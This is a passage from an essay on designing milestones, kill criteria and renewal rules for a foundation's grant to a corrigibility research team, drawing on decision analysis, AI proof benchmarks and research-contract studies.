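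Consciousness researchers have tried something similar. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a theory-neutral group judged two rival theories on predictions that the theories' supporters had agreed to in advance. The supporters then published their own interpretations, because the group expected disagreement to persist even after strict tests. The corrigibility team may also dispute its verdict, so the letter should make the judge's answer final for the gate.

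Negotiation can also weaken the test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another such collaboration, points out that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to one that is peripheral to the theories. The foundation should ask the team which part of its definition it would give up if the prediction failed. If the team wouldn't give up any part, it needs a different prediction.

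*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) offers a good design for the AI check. It set AI systems ten questions from its authors' unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. The corrigibility team could deposit an encrypted copy of its result before the model starts. The foundation also needs a strong AI setup, since a weak one would make the team's result look more impressive than it is. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) tested three academic teams' harnesses, which are programs that manage calls to a model, alongside a commercial chatbot.

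The foundation should run the check a second time with the team's definition added to the proposal. If the model can prove the corrigibility theorem only when given that definition, the team supplied the part that was hard to get elsewhere and still meets the milestone. Similarly, in the cryptography paper *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (2026), an AI model found both the construction and the proof, but the human authors had asked the question.

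**The kill criterion.** Annie Duke's template pairs a state with a date. In Lux Capital's *Why Quitters Are Heroes with Quit Author Annie Duke*, she gives the example of the 1 p.m. turnaround time on Everest. Climbers who haven't reached the summit by then must turn back, even if they are a hundred feet away, because they would otherwise descend dangerous ground in the dark. The grant's criterion likewise applies even if the team feels that close in December 2029.

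A kill criterion should never end a grant that the foundation would want to continue. Here, even a team that had found a general reason and beaten the AI model would be at only 9% when the criterion applied, below the 10% bar.

The schedule allows one renewal before the criterion applies. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly advises researchers whose time limit has run out to discuss progress with someone outside the project, and to extend at most once without testing the findings. The team adds that the period should be longer where feedback is slower, as it is for theorems.

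Duke also argues for writing the criterion early. In an interview for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, she describes a website where the economist Steven Levitt let people flip a virtual coin over decisions such as leaving a job. The people who quit were happier two and six months later than those who stayed, which suggests that when quitting feels like a close call, it is often overdue. But some of them quit on their own rather than because of the coin, so the groups may have differed anyway. Leaving a bad job is also only loosely like ending a grant.

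### From outcomes to decisions

If an outsider has already used a result by month 18, the foundation renews the grant. The table covers everybody else.

| General reason found | Prediction confirmed | AI matched the result | Belief | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 81% | Renew, and scale if tasks are waiting |
| No | Yes | No | 41% | Renew at the same size |
| Yes | No | No | 18% | Renew at the same size |
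| Yes | Yes | Yes | 54% | Redirect |
| No | Yes | Yes | 16% | Redirect |
| Yes | No | Yes | 6% | End with a tie-off grant |
| No | No | No | 3% | End with a tie-off grant |
| No | No | Yes | 1% | End with a tie-off grant |

Renewal means another $225,000 for 18 months. The 81% is probably too high, because the calculation treats the milestones as independent. A very capable team might meet all three even if its line of research is unsound.

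Redirecting the grant means paying one researcher $75,000 a year to choose definitions and design predictions, while an AI model writes the proofs. If AI would produce half the remaining value without the grant, and one researcher could produce the other half, the grant's cost and benefit both halve, so the bar stays the same.

Of 1,000 grants like this one, 200 would fund sound lines of research and 800 would fund unsound ones. By month 18, 106 of the sound lines would have a result. Following the table would end 21 of the other 94 sound lines and 638 of the unsound ones.

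NIH's *Milestone Driven Awards* describes a stricter rule, under which an award's funding ends if the researchers miss the milestone between one phase and the next. If the foundation required the corrigibility team to meet all three milestones, it would end 794 unsound lines instead of 638, but also 68 sound ones instead of 21. The gate would then be worth about $36,000 instead of $69,000. The strict rule suits a laboratory test that nearly every workable drug should pass, but half of the sound lines here would fail the prediction test.

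### Two histories

Suppose the team spends 2027 trying to repair all three definitions. It finds problems with each but no general reason for them, and the prediction it registers in December fails. In May 2028, the team has nothing for an AI model to match, so the foundation skips that check. The foundation's belief is 2%. The researchers say a fourth definition looks much better, and they may be right, but they said the same about the third.

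The foundation ends the grant in June and pays the $50,000 it had set aside, which covers a write-up of the failed repairs. Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals* (2023) reports Duke's recommendation to count lessons learned as progress, because people judged only on reaching the goal won't want to stop.

Suppose instead that in November 2027 the team proves that any system satisfying definition C will still satisfy it after rewriting itself. The theorem is elegant, a computer has checked every step of the proof, and other researchers praise it. While working on the proof, the team also found a general reason why definition B fails. But the prediction about definition C fails in the judge's environment, and nobody outside the team uses the theorem.

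The decision in this case depends on the AI check. If a model finds a comparable theorem from the original proposal, the belief is 6% and the grant ends. If it doesn't, the belief is 18% and the foundation renews the grant at the same size. The calculation doesn't include praise for the proof or the number of people who have read it.

In its second term, the team extends the theorem to systems that can copy themselves. Several papers cite it in their introductions, but none use it. By 31 December 2029, the belief has fallen to 9%, and the grant ends under the kill criterion. If the team had registered a second prediction and it had also failed, the belief would be 5%. By that date, the foundation has spent $450,000 on salaries and still owes the tie-off grant.

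The foundation is paying for a definition that people can use while they are still working out how to build controllable AI systems. Theorems sometimes become useful decades later, but this one remains available, and if someone finds a use for it, the foundation can fund the team again.

### Changing the assumptions

If the arrival rate is halved to 0.25, a lack of results is weaker evidence against the line, so the belief that it is sound after 18 months without a result is 15% instead of 11%. But a sound line now produces only $300,000 of results a year, so the first success and the four years after it are worth $1.8 million instead of $3 million. The belief needed to justify an 18-month commitment rises from 14% to about 38%.

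The foundation should therefore decline the grant at the start, when its belief is 20%. If it had already paid for the first term before learning that the rate was so slow, two decisions at the gate would change. For the team with the elegant theorem, the foundation's belief would be 24% instead of 18%, but it would end the grant instead of renewing it. It would also end the grant, instead of redirecting it, if a team's prediction held but the team found no general reason why and an AI model could match its result.

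A slow line of research can still be worth funding if success is valuable enough. If success were worth $6 million, the monthly bar would again be 10%, but it would take 39 months without results for the belief to fall that low. The first gate should then be at about month 36.

Letting the team choose the milestones does more harm. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) models a startup that wants its funding to last and controls what its investor learns about a two-stage project. If the project looks promising enough at the start, the startup promises only to announce when the project is finished. Otherwise, it has to offer a date on which it will disclose a missed milestone, and it picks the latest date the investor will accept. By the same logic, the corrigibility team could push its first gate back to about month 46, when the foundation would expect only to break even.

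Suppose the foundation keeps the date but lets the team choose the tests. The team drops the AI check and proposes two milestones. The first is a published critique of one definition, which 95% of sound lines of research and 90% of unsound ones would produce. The second is a prediction that would come true for 80% of sound lines and 60% of unsound ones. Meeting both would raise the belief that the line is sound only to 14%, about the minimum for renewal. Of the unsound lines, 54% would meet both, compared with only 2% under the foundation's own versions of the milestones.

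The worst mistake would be to accept the team's milestones but keep the old percentages, because the foundation would then think the line was 70% likely to be sound and might scale the grant. The silent team loses its grant in all these versions, while the team with the theorem could be renewed, scaled or ended.

Teams can still help write their milestones. In its cancelled competition, ARIA asked applicants to propose draft milestones, which it planned to finalise with the winner at the start of the project. The corrigibility foundation could do the same, but it should set the date itself.

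### Written gates or a trusted grantmaker

The foundation could leave all of this unwritten and promise that a grantmaker the team trusts will review the work at month 18 and decide. ARPA-E's managers have similar discretion, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*.

| How the foundation decides at month 18 | Worth of the gate |
|---|---|
| Grantmaker who is right 87% of the time | $94,000 |
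| The foundation's written milestones | $69,000 |
| Grantmaker who is right 77% of the time | $62,000 |
| Grantmaker who is right 62% of the time | $15,000 |
| Milestones the team chose | $5,000 |

A grantmaker would have to be correct about 79% of the time to match the written milestones. The unfiltered judgements in the TASTE study implied an accuracy of only about 62%, so the foundation should prefer good written milestones to an average reviewer. It should still prefer that reviewer to milestones that nearly any team could meet.

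The grantmaker's advantage grows when nobody can specify the research in advance. In *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, Lerner and Malmendier (2008) studied 580 agreements in which a company, usually a large drug firm, paid a biotechnology firm for research. When the parties couldn't name a lead product at the start, the funder was more likely to have an unconditional right to end the agreement, along with broader rights to the research if it did. The prospect of losing those rights discourages researchers from diverting the money to other projects. In the paper's model, the funder must also pay to end the agreement, which stops it from doing so opportunistically.

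A tie-off grant can play part of that role for the corrigibility team, provided the foundation pays the money only when it ends the grant early. Setting the $50,000 aside to pay whenever support ends would instead remove the foundation's temptation to continue a weak grant, but the foundation can't do both. Written milestones already give the team some protection from an arbitrary decision, so if the foundation uses them, it should set the money aside. If the team has only a grantmaker's promise, a payment that makes stopping costly is more useful. The foundation also has no patents to claim, so it has less power than a drug company to discourage a team from working on something else.

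The foundation should promise only a review if the team expects to change its question within months and the grantmaker understands the work and will still be there in 2028. It should set written gates if the grantmaker may leave, has close ties to the team, or will have only a day to decide.
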